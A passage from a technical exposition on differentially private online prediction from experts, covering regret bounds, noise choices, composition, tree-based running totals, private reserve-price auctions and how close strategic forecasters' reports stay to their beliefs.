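Regret is then at most 2√(T ln N), which is the best possible order for general loss functions. The parameter η is also the privacy level of a single selection. With N = 10 experts and T = 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.015 and the regret bound is about 300, or 0.03 per round.

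| Privacy level η | Cost of the noise | Change from one more round | Limit on regret | Most that one score can move a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,303 | 10 | 2,313 | 0.00025 |
| 0.005 | 461 | 50 | 511 | 0.00125 |
| 0.015 | 154 | 150 | 304 | 0.00375 |
| 0.05 | 46 | 500 | 546 | 0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 2,000 | 2,012 | 0.05 |

The last column is tanh(η/4), which follows from the same argument about odds used for the exponential mechanism. The same limit applies to one more round of scores. Using tanh(η/4) in place of η in the regret bound lowers the figure at 0.015 from 304 to about 190.

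A learner with honest experts would choose an η of about this size anyway, so it gets this much privacy without adding extra noise. Stronger privacy requires a smaller η, which means more noise. At η = 0.001, the noise alone could lose the learner 2,303 points, nearly a quarter of all the points available.

The learner still learns at η = 0.015 because the scores add up, even though each one has little effect. An expert who is 100 points ahead of a rival is 4.5 times as likely as the rival to be chosen, and one who is 500 points ahead is about 1,800 times as likely.

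Strong privacy requires many rounds. With 10 experts and only 100 rounds, the best η is 0.15. The guarantee also protects only one past score. If an expert changes all of her 10,000 reports, the combined privacy level is about 150, which gives no protection. Finally, the guarantee covers only one selection, but the learner makes a new one every round. The next section discusses these repeated selections.

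### One-step differential stability

The regret proof needs less than full differential privacy. It compares the learner's choice before a round with its choice after seeing that round, and never replaces one past round with another. Abernethy and colleagues call the property it does need one-step differential stability. If A is the algorithm, then for every round t, every sequence of losses and every set S of choices,

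Pr[A(first t − 1 rounds) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(first t rounds) ∈ S]

The inequality needs to hold only in this direction, because regret increases only if the real learner does worse than the imaginary one. An algorithm that is ε-private with respect to whole rounds always has this property, since a missing round is equivalent to one in which every loss is zero.

Abernethy and colleagues apply the inequality to losses instead of scores. In each round, the real learner's expected loss is at most e^ε times that of the version that looks one round ahead. Let L* be the best expert's total loss and R⁺ the regret of the look-ahead version. Then for ε up to 1,

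Regret ≤ e^ε(L* + R⁺) − L* ≤ 2εL* + 3R⁺

With suitable noise, regret is of order √(L* log N) + log N, where L*, the best expert's total loss, replaces the number of rounds in the first term. This is a large improvement when one expert is very good. If the best of 10 experts loses only 500 points in 10,000 rounds, the main term falls from 152 to 34, ignoring constants.

But the learner has to use less noise to get this lower regret. The best ε is now about √(log(N)/L*), or 0.068 in this example, compared with 0.015 before. When an expert predicts very well, minimizing regret requires giving each report more influence, so low regret and strong privacy coincide only when even the best expert loses a fair share of the points.

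### Follow the Private Leader

Neel, Roth and Wu (2018), in *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy*, start from privacy instead. Take any private algorithm that picks the best option from a dataset, and run it in each round on all the rounds so far. They call this Follow the Private Leader. If the algorithm is (ε, δ)-private and works by adding noise to the total losses and choosing the exact minimum, then its average regret per round is of order

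ε + δ + E[max |Z|]/T

The proof is the same as the one above, comparing the algorithm with Be the Leader, which also uses the current round. Neel and colleagues describe the theorem as folklore. For Laplace or Gumbel noise, the expected maximum of the noise is of order log(N)/ε, so the best ε is again about √(log(N)/T).

The requirement that the algorithm minimise a noisy total matters because privacy alone does not ensure low regret. A learner that picks experts uniformly at random is perfectly private, with ε = 0, but its regret can grow in proportion to T. Its look-ahead version does no better, because it also picks at random. Stability guarantees only that the real learner does nearly as well as its look-ahead version, so regret is low only if the look-ahead version does well. Neel and colleagues leave open whether every private learning algorithm can serve as an efficient building block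 for a no-regret learner.

Kalai and Vempala recommended perturbed leaders partly because they can handle huge sets of options, such as all the routes through a road network, for which Multiplicative Weights is too slow. The learner needs only a fast method of finding the best option for given totals. Neel and colleagues also prove that for some sets of N options, any fast private algorithm of this type must add noise that grows as a power of N, whereas a slow one could add noise that grows only as the logarithm of N. With a million options, the logarithm is about 14, while the square root, one such power, is 1,000.

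### Noise with light tails

The only property of Laplace noise that the privacy proof used is that moving the threshold by 1 changes the probability of exceeding it by at most a fixed factor. This is equivalent to a bound on the hazard rate, which is the density at a point divided by the probability of exceeding that point. The hazard rate is at most 1/b for Laplace and exponential noise of scale b, and at most η for Gumbel noise of scale 1/η.

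Gaussian noise fails this test because its tails are too light. Suppose Ann and Ben each get Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 93, about the same as that of Laplace noise with ε = 0.015. If their scores are tied, an extra point for Ann multiplies her chance of selection by 1.006. If she trails by 1,000 points, the factor is 1.06, and at 5,000 points it is 1.34. The factor keeps growing with the gap, so no single ε bounds it for every sequence, whereas with Laplace noise it never exceeds 1.015.

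These chances are extremely small, however. When Ann trails by 1,000 points, the Gaussian learner picks her less than once in ten trillion rounds. One point never changes her probability by more than about 0.003, so the noise still limits what she can gain. Gaussian noise also satisfies the weaker (ε, δ) definition, and Abernethy and colleagues use it in this way to prove regret bounds for other learning problems. The difference matters more when a proof depends on comparing a small gain with an even smaller loss. Frongillo and colleagues report that their proof of approximate truthfulness does not work for Gaussian noise, apparently because its hazard rate is unbounded.

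Heavy tails do not cause this problem. Abernethy and colleagues obtain their regret bound for Gamma, Gumbel, Fréchet, Weibull and Pareto noise. Fréchet and Pareto noise have heavier tails than Laplace noise. With the paper's settings, the Gamma and Weibull distributions are both the exponential distribution, so the list covers only four kinds of noise.

### Regularised algorithms that are stable but not private

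A learner can also get stability from a penalty. Follow the Regularised Leader chooses the probabilities p₁, …, p_N that maximise

Σᵢ pᵢGᵢ − R(p)/η

where the penalty R is higher when the probabilities are more unequal. If R is the negative of the entropy, the result is Multiplicative Weights. Suggala and Netrapalli cite a proof that every version of Follow the Perturbed Leader is also a regularised algorithm, with a penalty that depends on the noise. But some penalties produce algorithms that are stable without being private.

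One of them is half the sum of the squared probabilities. With two experts, Ann's probability is then

0.5 + η × (Ann's lead)/2

up to a maximum of 1 and down to a minimum of 0. At η = 0.01, one point never moves it by more than 0.005, and with a well-chosen η the learner's regret is of order √T. But if Ann trails by exactly 100 points, her probability is 0, and an extra point raises it to 0.005. Like Birrell and Pass's voting rule, the algorithm therefore satisfies only the weaker definition of privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.005.

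Pure privacy requires that one point change each probability by at most a fixed proportion of its value. Entropy has this property, and so do two other penalties that Abernethy and colleagues study, Tsallis entropy (a generalisation of entropy) and the log barrier (the sum of −log pᵢ over the experts). These two limit an unlikely expert's probability to a smaller proportional change than a likely one's. This extra stability helps in bandit problems, where the learner sees only the score of the option it picked and has to rely on very noisy estimates for the others.

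Privacy also depends on what the learner does with the probabilities. Suppose Ann forecasts 0.2 and Ben 0.8, and Multiplicative Weights gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the learner draws one of them at random, its choice is private. If it announces the weighted average instead, the forecast is 0.44. An extra point for Ben at η = 0.015 changes this to 0.442, so the forecast is stable but, like the regularised median, not private. A learner concerned only with regret still has good reason to announce the average, because under a convex loss, such as quadratic loss, the average never has a higher loss than the random draw has in expectation.

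Agarwal and Singh restore privacy by adding noise to the totals before the regularised algorithm uses them. The learner can then compute anything from the noisy totals, including a weighted average of forecasts it already has, without adding more noise, because these computations are post-processing.

Suggala and Netrapalli prove that no deterministic algorithm can achieve low regret in general on non-convex problems, such as training a neural network, so a penalty without randomness is not enough. Follow the Perturbed Leader with exponential noise achieves regret of order √T if the learner can find a nearly optimal choice for the perturbed totals. However, Suggala and Netrapalli measure stability as the average distance between one choice and the next, and a short distance does not by itself make the choice private.

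## How influence adds up over many rounds

Under Multiplicative Weights, an expert's score from the first round stays in her total, so a lie in that round can affect every later selection. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate makes each selection differentially private with ε = 0.015. If the lie can raise her probability of being selected by at most 0.015 in each later round, it can gain her up to about 150 expected selections in total.

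The tighter limit of tanh(ε/4) per selection gives a total of about 37, which an expert can reach. Suppose Ann and Ben would stay tied throughout, with the other eight experts far behind. An extra point for Ann in the first round raises her chance of selection from 0.5 to 0.50375 in every later round, which adds up to about 37 selections. Ann can gain that point by lying. If she would honestly have reported 0 and the event happens, reporting 1 raises her score from 0 to 1. But a proper loss penalises lies on average, and a later section uses the curvature of the loss to show how close forward-looking experts' reports stay to their beliefs.

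Without that argument, there is almost no limit on the influence of an expert who lies in every round. After 400 lies, her chance of selection could differ by as much as 0.9 from what it would have been if she had been honest. Over the whole contest, the limits on this difference add up to about 9,800 of the 10,000 selections.

The learner also reveals more about each report as it makes more selections. Suppose an observer knows every other score and wants to guess whether Ann got her extra point. If both cases are equally likely at first, seeing one selection lets him guess correctly 50.2 per cent of the time. Seeing all 10,000 raises this to about 65 per cent, because the extra point adds 37 to a count whose standard deviation is only 50. One-step differential stability does not address this, since it concerns each selection separately. Abernethy and colleagues say that designing private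 algorithms is not their aim.

### Composition

A privacy guarantee for each selection implies a weaker one for the whole sequence. The probability of a sequence of selections is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If changing one report multiplies each of these k probabilities by at most e^ε₀, it multiplies their product by at most e^(kε₀). This is called basic composition. For 10,000 selections at ε₀ = 0.015, it gives a combined ε of 150, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

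Advanced composition gives a much lower figure in exchange for a small δ. Take the logarithm of the ratio between a sequence's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. Each selection adds something between −ε₀ and ε₀ to this logarithm, and much of it cancels out. On average, a selection adds at most about ε₀²/2. The total exceeds its average by more than ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ)) with a probability of at most δ, so the sequence is (ε, δ)-private with

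ε ≈ kε₀²/2 + ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ))

For the 10,000 selections and a δ of one in a million, this is 1.1 + 7.9 = 9. *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with larger constants, which gives 17. Both figures are far below 150 but still too high to give much protection.

To reach ε = 1 for the whole sequence, the learner would have to cut its learning rate from 0.015 to about 0.0019, which would raise the limit on its regret from about 300 to 1,250. Under basic composition, it would need a learning rate of 0.0001, and the limit would exceed the 10,000 points available. Only basic composition is available for pure privacy, where δ is 0, as Li, Wang and Ye (2024) point out in *The Limits of Differential Privacy in Online Learning*.

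### A tree of running totals

Composition is expensive here because the learner adds fresh noise to the same old scores every round. In 2010, Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced a method that reuses noise, and Agarwal and Singh build on it. The learner stores noisy sums over blocks of rounds and combines them to estimate each expert's running total. For one expert and eight rounds, it works as follows:

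1. After every round, the learner stores that round's score plus noise.
2. After rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8, it also stores the sum of the last two true scores, plus fresh noise.
3. After rounds 4 and 8, it does the same for the last four scores.
4. After round 8, it does the same for all eight.

To estimate a running total, the learner adds up the fewest stored sums that cover the rounds so far.

| After round | Blocks that make up the total | Noise terms |
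|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 2 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 1 |

The blocks form a binary tree, with single rounds at the bottom and the block of eight at the top. Each score enters four stored sums. The score from round 3, for example, enters the sums for rounds 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. If each stored sum gets Laplace noise of scale 4/ε, it is private at ε/4, and the four together are private at ε. The running totals and any choices the learner bases on them are post-processing of the noisy sums, so they are also private at ε.

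The learner could instead add fresh noise to every running total, or add noise to each score once and sum the noisy scores. The table gives the largest standard deviation of the noise in any running total at ε = 1.

| Rounds | Fresh noise on every total | Noise on each score | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 141 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 million | 1,414 | 123 |

The tree is worse than adding noise to each score when there are eight rounds, but it is better in long contests because the number of blocks containing a given score grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

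### The cost of protecting the whole sequence

Agarwal and Singh use the tree to make the entire sequence of choices ε-private. Their protected unit is one round, including every expert's loss in it. They prove a regret of order

√(T log N) + N log N log²T / ε

The first term is the best possible regret without privacy. The second has a factor of N because changing one round can change all N losses, so each total needs N times as much noise as it would with a single expert.

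Agarwal and Singh say that privacy is free when ε is at least 1/√T, but this ignores N and the logarithms. For 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and ε = 1, leaving out constants, the first term is 152 and the second is about 1,950. At ε = 1/√T = 0.01, the second is about 195,000, far more than the points available. With ε = 1, the second term becomes smaller than the first only in much longer contests, such as one with 100 million rounds, where the two terms are about 15,000 and 7,800.

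A smaller protected unit would better suit the question of lying. An expert can change her own report but not her rivals' reports or the outcome, so neighbouring datasets need to differ only in her loss. The noise can then be N times smaller, which reduces the second term from 1,950 to 195 in the example with 10,000 rounds.

In the bandit setting, where the learner sees only the loss of the expert it picked, Agarwal and Singh add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each observed loss and pass the result to an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each loss enters the algorithm once, so everything that follows is post-processing and they do not need a tree. Regret is of order √(NT log N)/ε, up to a logarithmic factor in T. Because 1/ε multiplies the main term, halving ε doubles the whole bound. Agarwal and Singh leave open whether a private bandit algorithm can confine the effect of privacy to a separate term,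 as in the full-information case.

### Changing experts less often

A learner can also save privacy by keeping the same expert for many rounds. Asi, Feldman and colleagues do this with a lazy version of Multiplicative Weights. After each round, the learner does the following:

1. With a small probability p, it draws a new expert from the current Multiplicative Weights probabilities, whatever the losses were.
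2. Otherwise, it keeps its current expert with probability (1 − η)^(her latest loss). If it does not keep her, it draws a new expert in the same way as in step 1.

In each round, each expert has almost the same chance of being in use as under ordinary Multiplicative Weights, so expected regret is almost unchanged. The learner uses old scores only when it draws again, so there are fewer private choices to compose. Step 1 is necessary because step 2 never replaces an expert whose latest loss was 0, so without step 1 any replacement would show that the previous expert's latest loss was not 0.

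For pure privacy, the regret is of order √T log N/ε, without the factor of N. But the constants are large. With 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and ε = 1, the paper's settings allow at most 400 draws and a learning rate of 0.0005, and its regret bound is about 4,600. The bound falls below 0.05 per round only after roughly a million rounds.

Allowing a small δ reduces the extra regret from privacy to a separate term of order T^(1/3) log N/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. *Private Online Learning via Lazy Algorithms* (Asi, Koren and colleagues, 2024) reduces this term further, to T^(1/3) log N/ε^(2/3). Its algorithm groups rounds into batches and bases each decision to redraw only on the latest batch, so a changed loss affects just one such decision. When N grows no faster than a power of T, the learner can match the best non-private regret with ε as low as about T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/6)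 before. For 10,000 rounds, these are 0.1 and 0.22. But the new bound has a larger logarithmic factor, so its advantage appears only in much longer contests. The paper also proves that lazy algorithms of this kind cannot do much better, so further progress would require a different method.

As the previous section showed, privacy conflicts with low regret when one expert is very good, because the learner then needs a higher learning rate. Li and Ye (2026), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses*, largely remove this conflict for contests whose losses are fixed in advance. Their learner considers replacing its current expert only after a noisy test indicates that she has lost a certain amount. A good expert takes a long time to lose that much, so the learner makes few draws and can use a higher learning rate for each. Its regret is of order √(L*/ε), apart from logarithmic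 factors and smaller terms, where L* is the best expert's total loss.

Li and Ye's result concerns long contests. For 10,000 rounds, their proof of the pure version caps the learning rate at ε/46,000. At ε = 1, even a 10,000-point lead would then improve an expert's odds by only about 24 per cent.

Learning is easier if each round's losses are independent draws from one distribution. For this case, Asi, Feldman and colleagues give an algorithm that updates its choice only at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time using the most recent half of the data. No two updates use the same round's data, so the privacy guarantee doesn't weaken as updates accumulate, and privacy adds only a term of order log N log T/ε to regret. Competing with a best expert that changes over time is harder. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) gives the first private algorithms for this problem, but its algorithm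 for losses fixed in advance builds a set of experts whose size grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

Privacy unavoidably adds some regret. Li and colleagues prove that a private learner's regret must be at least of order log N log T/ε in long contests, even if one expert never loses a point. Without privacy, a learner with a perfect expert can keep its losses below a limit that does not depend on T.

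A simplified version of the proof shows why the number of rounds matters. Suppose nothing informative happens until k rounds in a row favour a new expert, and that this run could start at any of 1,000 points. For each starting point, the learner should have at least an even chance of switching to that expert by the end of the run. Removing the run changes k rounds, so on data with no run, the learner must still switch at that point with probability at least 0.5 × e^(−kε). If it can switch only once, these 1,000 probabilities add up to at most 1. So k is at least ln(500)/ε, or about 62 rounds at ε = 0.1. The learner may lose points in all of those rounds before it switches. The full proof also covers learners that switch repeatedly.

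### When people react to earlier choices

Most of these regret bounds assume an oblivious adversary, who fixes all the losses before the contest begins. An adaptive adversary chooses each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier selections. Real experts are adaptive because they can see who is winning and change their reports.

Reactions can make a single lie much more valuable. Suppose Ben gives up and scores 0 in every later round if Ann wins more than 2,509 of the first 5,000 selections. Ann's extra point in the first round raises the chance of this from 39 to 60 per cent. If Ben gives up and Ann keeps scoring well, she wins nearly all of the last 5,000 selections instead of half. Her one extra point is therefore worth more than 500 selections on average, compared with 37 when Ben did not react. The earlier limits of 37 and 150 do not apply here because they require everyone's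 later scores to stay fixed.

Privacy for the whole interaction covers such reactions. Asi, Feldman and colleagues compare two versions of the contest that differ in one round's data, and let later losses depend on the selections in any way. The probability of any complete sequence of selections may differ between the versions by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ under the weaker definition. Li and colleagues note that for pure privacy (δ = 0), this condition is equivalent to the ordinary definition with fixed data.

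The proof for a single outcome then applies to the whole contest. At ε = 0.1, one lie can raise the expected value of a final prize by at most 5 per cent of the prize. An expert who wants as many selections as possible can receive between 0 and 10,000, so one lie can gain that expert at most 500 selections in expectation. The learner would need an ε of about 0.0075 for the whole contest to lower that limit to 37.

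Adaptive adversaries also make low regret harder to achieve under privacy. Without privacy, the best possible rate is √(T log N) whether or not the adversary adapts. Asi and colleagues prove that the best private rate against an adaptive adversary can be much worse. They use a dataset of people's answers to many yes/no questions, with two experts for each question, one for each answer. In each round, the adversary picks a random person and gives a loss of 0 to the experts who match that person's answers. The learner can do well by finding a question on which everyone agrees and picking the expert with the right answer. Once it does, the adversary gives both experts for that question a loss of 1 in all later rounds, so the learner has to find another question. To keep its regret low, the learner would have to reveal the common answers to most of the questions, which privacy does not allow.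 An oblivious adversary cannot do this because it does not know which question the learner will choose.

Li and Ye strengthen this result for the weaker definition of privacy. They make a learner more private by showing it each round's losses only with a small probability, then apply the earlier lower bound to it. The table compares the main results, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in T and 1/δ.

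| How losses arise | Privacy | Regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Pure | √(T log N) + log N/ε | Asi and colleagues, 2022 |
| Fixed in advance | Pure | √T log N/ε | Asi and colleagues, 2022 |
| Fixed in advance | With δ | √(T log N) + T^(1/3) log N/ε^(2/3) | Asi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Adaptive | Pure | √(T log N) + N log N/ε | Agarwal and Singh |
| Adaptive, N at least 2T | Pure, ε at most 0.1 | At least proportional to T | Asi and colleagues, 2022 |
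| Adaptive, N at least 2T | With δ | At least √T/ε, up to a maximum of order T | Li and Ye |

The last two results require at least 20,000 experts for a contest of 10,000 rounds, so they do not rule out a private learner with ten experts. They also assume an adversary who wants the learner to fail, whereas experts who want the learner to select them may do less damage.

### Reserve prices for returning bidders

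Privacy for a whole sequence is more useful when each person takes part in only a few rounds. A seller who holds many auctions, such as an online advertising exchange, may see each bidder in only a few of them. In each round she sells one item by a second-price auction with a reserve price, the lowest price she will accept. The winner pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is greater, and honest bidding is still a dominant strategy for any fixed reserve. But if the seller learns the reserve from past bids, a bidder who expects to return may bid low now to get a lower reserve later.

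*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2018) and *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (Jacob Abernethy and others, 2019) apply differential privacy to this problem. The basic idea can be worked out from the tree method. The seller treats each of N possible reserves as an expert and scores it each round by the revenue it would have earned from that round's bids. She chooses each new reserve from the noisy running totals of these scores, so the whole sequence of reserves is ε-private with respect to the bids in any one round.

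Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and a bidder takes part in k auctions. Lying never helps him in the current auction, and each lie can improve his expected utility in each of his later auctions by at most tanh(ε/2). His first lie can affect k − 1 later auctions, his second k − 2, and so on, so his total gain is at most

(k(k − 1)/2) × tanh(ε/2)

For 10 auctions and ε = 0.001, this is 0.0225, or about 2 per cent of the highest possible value of one item. Impatience also limits the gain. If a bidder cares about each auction only 90 per cent as much as the one before, he gains at most 90 × tanh(ε/2), or 0.045 for the same ε, however many auctions he enters.

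The seller's revenue loss follows from Agarwal and Singh's bound. To keep the total gain from lying constant, she must reduce ε in proportion to 1/k², so the revenue she loses to privacy grows with k². Her average loss per auction therefore shrinks towards zero only if k grows more slowly than √T/log T. With a billion auctions, 20 possible reserves and ε = 0.001, the average loss is about 0.026, leaving out constants, plus up to 0.05 because she considers only 20 prices. If bidders return 100 times instead of 10, limiting their gain to a similar amount requires ε = 0.00001, and the bound on her average loss rises above 1, which makes it useless.

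The argument also requires the seller to keep the bids secret. A winner who pays more than the reserve learns the second-highest bid exactly, and if he reacts to it in later auctions, the privacy of the reserves does not limit the effect. A bidder with several accounts counts as one person, so k has to include all of those accounts.

Bids can differ noticeably from true values even when the gain from lying is small, because bidding slightly too low costs very little. Suppose the price a bidder has to beat is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Bidding s below his value costs him s²/2 on average, since he loses the item because of the lower bid only when the price falls between his bid and his value. With ten auctions and ε = 0.001, lying in the first auction can gain him at most 0.0045 in the later ones, so he would never bid more than about 0.095 below his value in the first.

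## When experts' reports stay close to their beliefs

When the learner scores experts with the quadratic loss, they are in the same position as the returning bidder. The penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size, so a small incentive to lie leads only to a small lie. Frongillo and colleagues use this to prove that experts who compete for selection report almost exactly what they believe, even if they care about selections far in the future. Their result limits the distance between an expert's report and her belief, whereas differential privacy limits what she can gain by lying, which can leave her nearly indifferent between reports.

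### Dominated reports

One report strictly dominates another if it gives the expert a higher expected utility whatever the other experts report. A mechanism is report-approximately truthful, with distance γ, if every report further than γ from the expert's belief is strictly dominated by some other report. At least one report must also be undominated, since otherwise she could always find a better one. If γ is 0.02 and Ann's belief is 0.7, she should report something between 0.68 and 0.72. She can rule out any report outside that range without knowing anything about the other experts, though her best report within it depends on them.

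Privacy alone does not keep reports close to beliefs. As with the company's vote, the organiser of a winner-take-all contest can make it private at ε = 0.1 by picking a winner at random 29 times in 30, but everyone's best report stays the same. If Alice believes 0.5 and the other reports are 0.9 and 0.1, she still does best to report more than 0.9, which gives her a 0.339 chance of winning, compared with 0.322 if she reports her belief. Her best report is at least 0.4 from her belief, however rarely the organiser uses the scores.

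### What a small lie costs

The quadratic score is 1 − (r − y)², where r is the report and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. For an expert with belief b, the expected score is

1 − b(1 − b) − (r − b)²

She controls only the last term, which is zero if she is honest, so the score is proper. On average, she loses 0.0001 points if her report is 0.01 from her belief, 0.01 points if it is 0.1 away, and 0.25 points if it is 0.5 away.

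The score 1 − |r − y| looks reasonable but is not proper. An expert who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.58 points from an honest report and 0.7 points from reporting 1.

A proper scoring rule does not guarantee truthful reports when experts care about being selected, as Freeman and colleagues showed for Multiplicative Weights. An expert values a point by how much it raises her chance of selection, which may be more if the event happens than if it doesn't. She then shades her report towards the outcome in which a point helps her more.

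### How far she shades her report

Fix all the other reports and outcomes, and consider one expert's report in one round. Let k₁ be the rate at which her chance of selection rises with her score if the event happens, and k₀ the rate if it does not. Raising her report slightly increases her score at the rate 2(1 − r) if the event happens and lowers it at the rate 2r if it does not. At her best report, the two effects balance:

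b × k₁ × (1 − r) = (1 − b) × k₀ × r

or, equivalently,

r/(1 − r) = b/(1 − b) × k₁/k₀

Her reported odds equal the odds she believes multiplied by the relative value of a point in the two cases. If k₁ and k₀ are equal, she reports her belief.

Under Multiplicative Weights, extra points raise an expert's selection probability p at the rate ηp(1 − p). This explains why Freeman and colleagues' expert, who believes an event has probability 0.5, does best to report about 0.51 when η is 0.1. Her selection probability is about 0.350 if the event happens and 0.328 if it does not, so a point is worth 3.3 per cent more to her if it happens, and she reports odds of 1.033 to 1.

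When η is small, k₁ and k₀ are close together for every set of rivals. A change in the outcome changes her total score, and each rival's, by at most 1, so her odds of selection change by a factor of at most e^(2η). The product p(1 − p) never changes by a larger factor than the odds do, so k₁/k₀ lies between e^(−2η) and e^(2η). Over so small a range, her chance of selection is nearly linear in her score, and someone who wants to maximise a linear function of a proper score should report honestly.

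The odds she reports thus differ from the odds she believes by a factor of at most e^(2η). In probabilities, her best report is within tanh(η/2) of her belief, or about η/2. If she reports above this range, a slightly lower report would improve her chance of selection, whatever the other reports and outcomes are. If she reports below it, a slightly higher report would do the same. Each report outside the range is therefore strictly dominated by another report.

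Frongillo and colleagues state a looser limit, 4η for any η below 1/4, because they use estimates that cover a family of regularised algorithms. Their proof also shows that for small η an expert's expected chance of selection is a concave function of her report, so it has a single peak.

### Experts who care about later rounds

Because scores stay in the totals, a report in round 5 affects the selection in round 500 in the same way as the selection in round 6. By the argument above, the best report for any later selection is within γ of her belief b. The best reports for rounds 6 and 500 may differ, but raising her report further above b + γ lowers her chance of selection in each round. It therefore lowers any weighted sum of her chances with nonnegative weights.

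Frongillo and colleagues can therefore allow experts to have almost any attitude to the future. An expert's priorities may even change from round to round in ways that contradict her earlier plans. But she must care at least slightly about some later selection, so the learner makes one more selection after the last round.

The limit on the distance does not grow with the number of later selections, unlike the previous section's limits on the gain from lying. There, an extra point in the first round was worth about 37 selections to Ann. But a lie gets her extra points only if she is lucky. If she believes 0.2 and reports 1, she expects to lose 0.64 points, and therefore about 24 selections.

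However, the incentive to stay within the limit can be tiny. Suppose ten experts are tied and η is 0.0048. An expert who misreports by 0.1 in one round lowers her chance of being chosen in each later selection by about four in a million. Over 10,000 selections, she can expect to be chosen 0.04 fewer times, which may be too small a loss to deter her. She loses more if she misreports repeatedly. If she misreports by 0.1 in all 10,000 rounds, she expects to lose 100 points, which lowers her final odds of selection by 38 per cent.

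For the same reason, a forecaster has little to gain by working out how best to shade her report. Frongillo and colleagues still worry that some will spend time modelling their rivals instead of improving their forecasts. A learner could discourage this with an even smaller η, but then it would take longer to find the best expert. Frongillo and colleagues leave open how small η would have to be before forecasters stopped modelling their rivals.

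### Laplace noise and Gaussian noise

The same argument works for Report Noisy Max with Laplace noise. The value of an extra point is now the density of the expert's noise at the threshold she has to beat. A change in the outcome moves this threshold by at most 2. For noise of scale b, the density therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2/b), which replaces the earlier e^(2η).

Frongillo and colleagues prove that Report Noisy Max is report-approximately truthful with γ = 4/b. The privacy level of one selection is 1/b for Laplace noise and η for Multiplicative Weights, so the stated γ is four times the privacy level for both mechanisms. The more exact calculation gives a γ of about half the privacy level.

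Privacy and reports that stay close to beliefs go together here because both depend on ratios. Privacy requires that one point never change a chance of selection by more than a small factor. Reports stay close to beliefs only if one point never changes the value of the next point by more than a small factor. An algorithm can limit each expert's influence without meeting this requirement.

For example, with two experts and η = 0.01, the regularised algorithm that penalises squared probabilities gives Ann no chance of selection if she trails by 100 points or more. Suppose she trails by 100.2 and believes 0.5, while Ben reports 0.5, which guarantees him a score of 0.75. If Ann reports honestly, she also scores 0.75 and still has no chance. If she reports 1 and the event happens, she scores 1, which cuts her deficit to 99.95 points and gives her a chance of 0.00025. Her best report is therefore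 as far from her belief as possible, and it raises her expected chance of selection by about one in 8,000. If she trailed by 102 points, no report could help her in the next selection, so none would dominate any other.

Gaussian noise causes a similar problem, because its density falls faster and faster in the tails. Suppose Ann believes 0.5, Ben reports 0, and the learner adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 93 to each total. If Ann trails by 1,000 points, her best report for the next selection is about 0.515. If she trails by 5,000, it is about 0.58. With Laplace noise of the same standard deviation, her best report would stay below 0.504 however far she trailed.

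The largest possible distortion does not shrink in longer contests. The distortion depends on Ann's deficit divided by the square of the standard deviation. Her deficit can grow in proportion to T, and the square grows at roughly the same rate because the learner increases the standard deviation roughly in proportion to √T to keep regret low. Distortion this large affects only experts so far behind that the learner will almost certainly never select them, so it may do little harm to the forecasts the learner uses. But it means that no small γ holds for every expert in every situation.

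*No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) gives a general condition on the noise. Before scaling, the logarithm of its density must never have a slope steeper than some constant B. Laplace noise meets the condition with B = 1, and so does hyperbolic noise, which is smoother but has similar tails. When the learner multiplies the noise by b, an expert's best report is within 2B/(b − 2B) of their belief. For Laplace noise with a large b, this is about 2/b, half of Frongillo and colleagues' figure.

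Gaussian noise fails the condition, but that alone does not establish Sadeghi and Fazel's conclusion that it is not incentive compatible. Gumbel noise also fails the condition, because its density falls extremely fast on the left, yet adding Gumbel noise is the same as running Multiplicative Weights, which is report-approximately truthful. The calculation for Ann is better evidence against Gaussian noise.

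### From honest reports to belief regret

Once reports are close to beliefs, an ordinary regret bound also limits belief regret. The quadratic score changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the report, so a misreport of at most γ changes an expert's score by at most 2γ per round. Frongillo and colleagues add this to a standard bound for regularised algorithms. With γ = 4η, they get

Belief regret ≤ ln(N)/η + 2ηT + 8ηT

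The last term accounts for misreporting. The best choice of η is √(ln(N)/(10T)), which gives a bound of 2√(10 T ln N), so belief regret grows at the same rate in T and N as ordinary regret with honest experts.

For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0048, reports are within about 0.019 of beliefs, and the bound is about 960. Of that, about 480 comes from learning slowly, 96 from the ordinary effect of one round, and 384 from misreporting. If the experts were honest, the learner could use η = 0.043, and the sharpest standard bound, √(T ln(N)/2), would be about 107.

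| Rounds, with 10 experts | η | Largest distance from belief | Bound on belief regret | Standard bound with honest experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.19 | 96 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 303 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 0.0048 | 0.019 | 960 | 107 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00048 | 0.0019 | 9,597 | 1,073 |

For 100 rounds, the bound on belief regret is nearly the total number of points available, so it is useless.

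The ninefold gap between the last two columns comes mostly from loose estimates. Combining the more exact distance of η/2 with the sharper standard analysis gives

Belief regret ≤ ln(N)/η + ηT/8 + ηT

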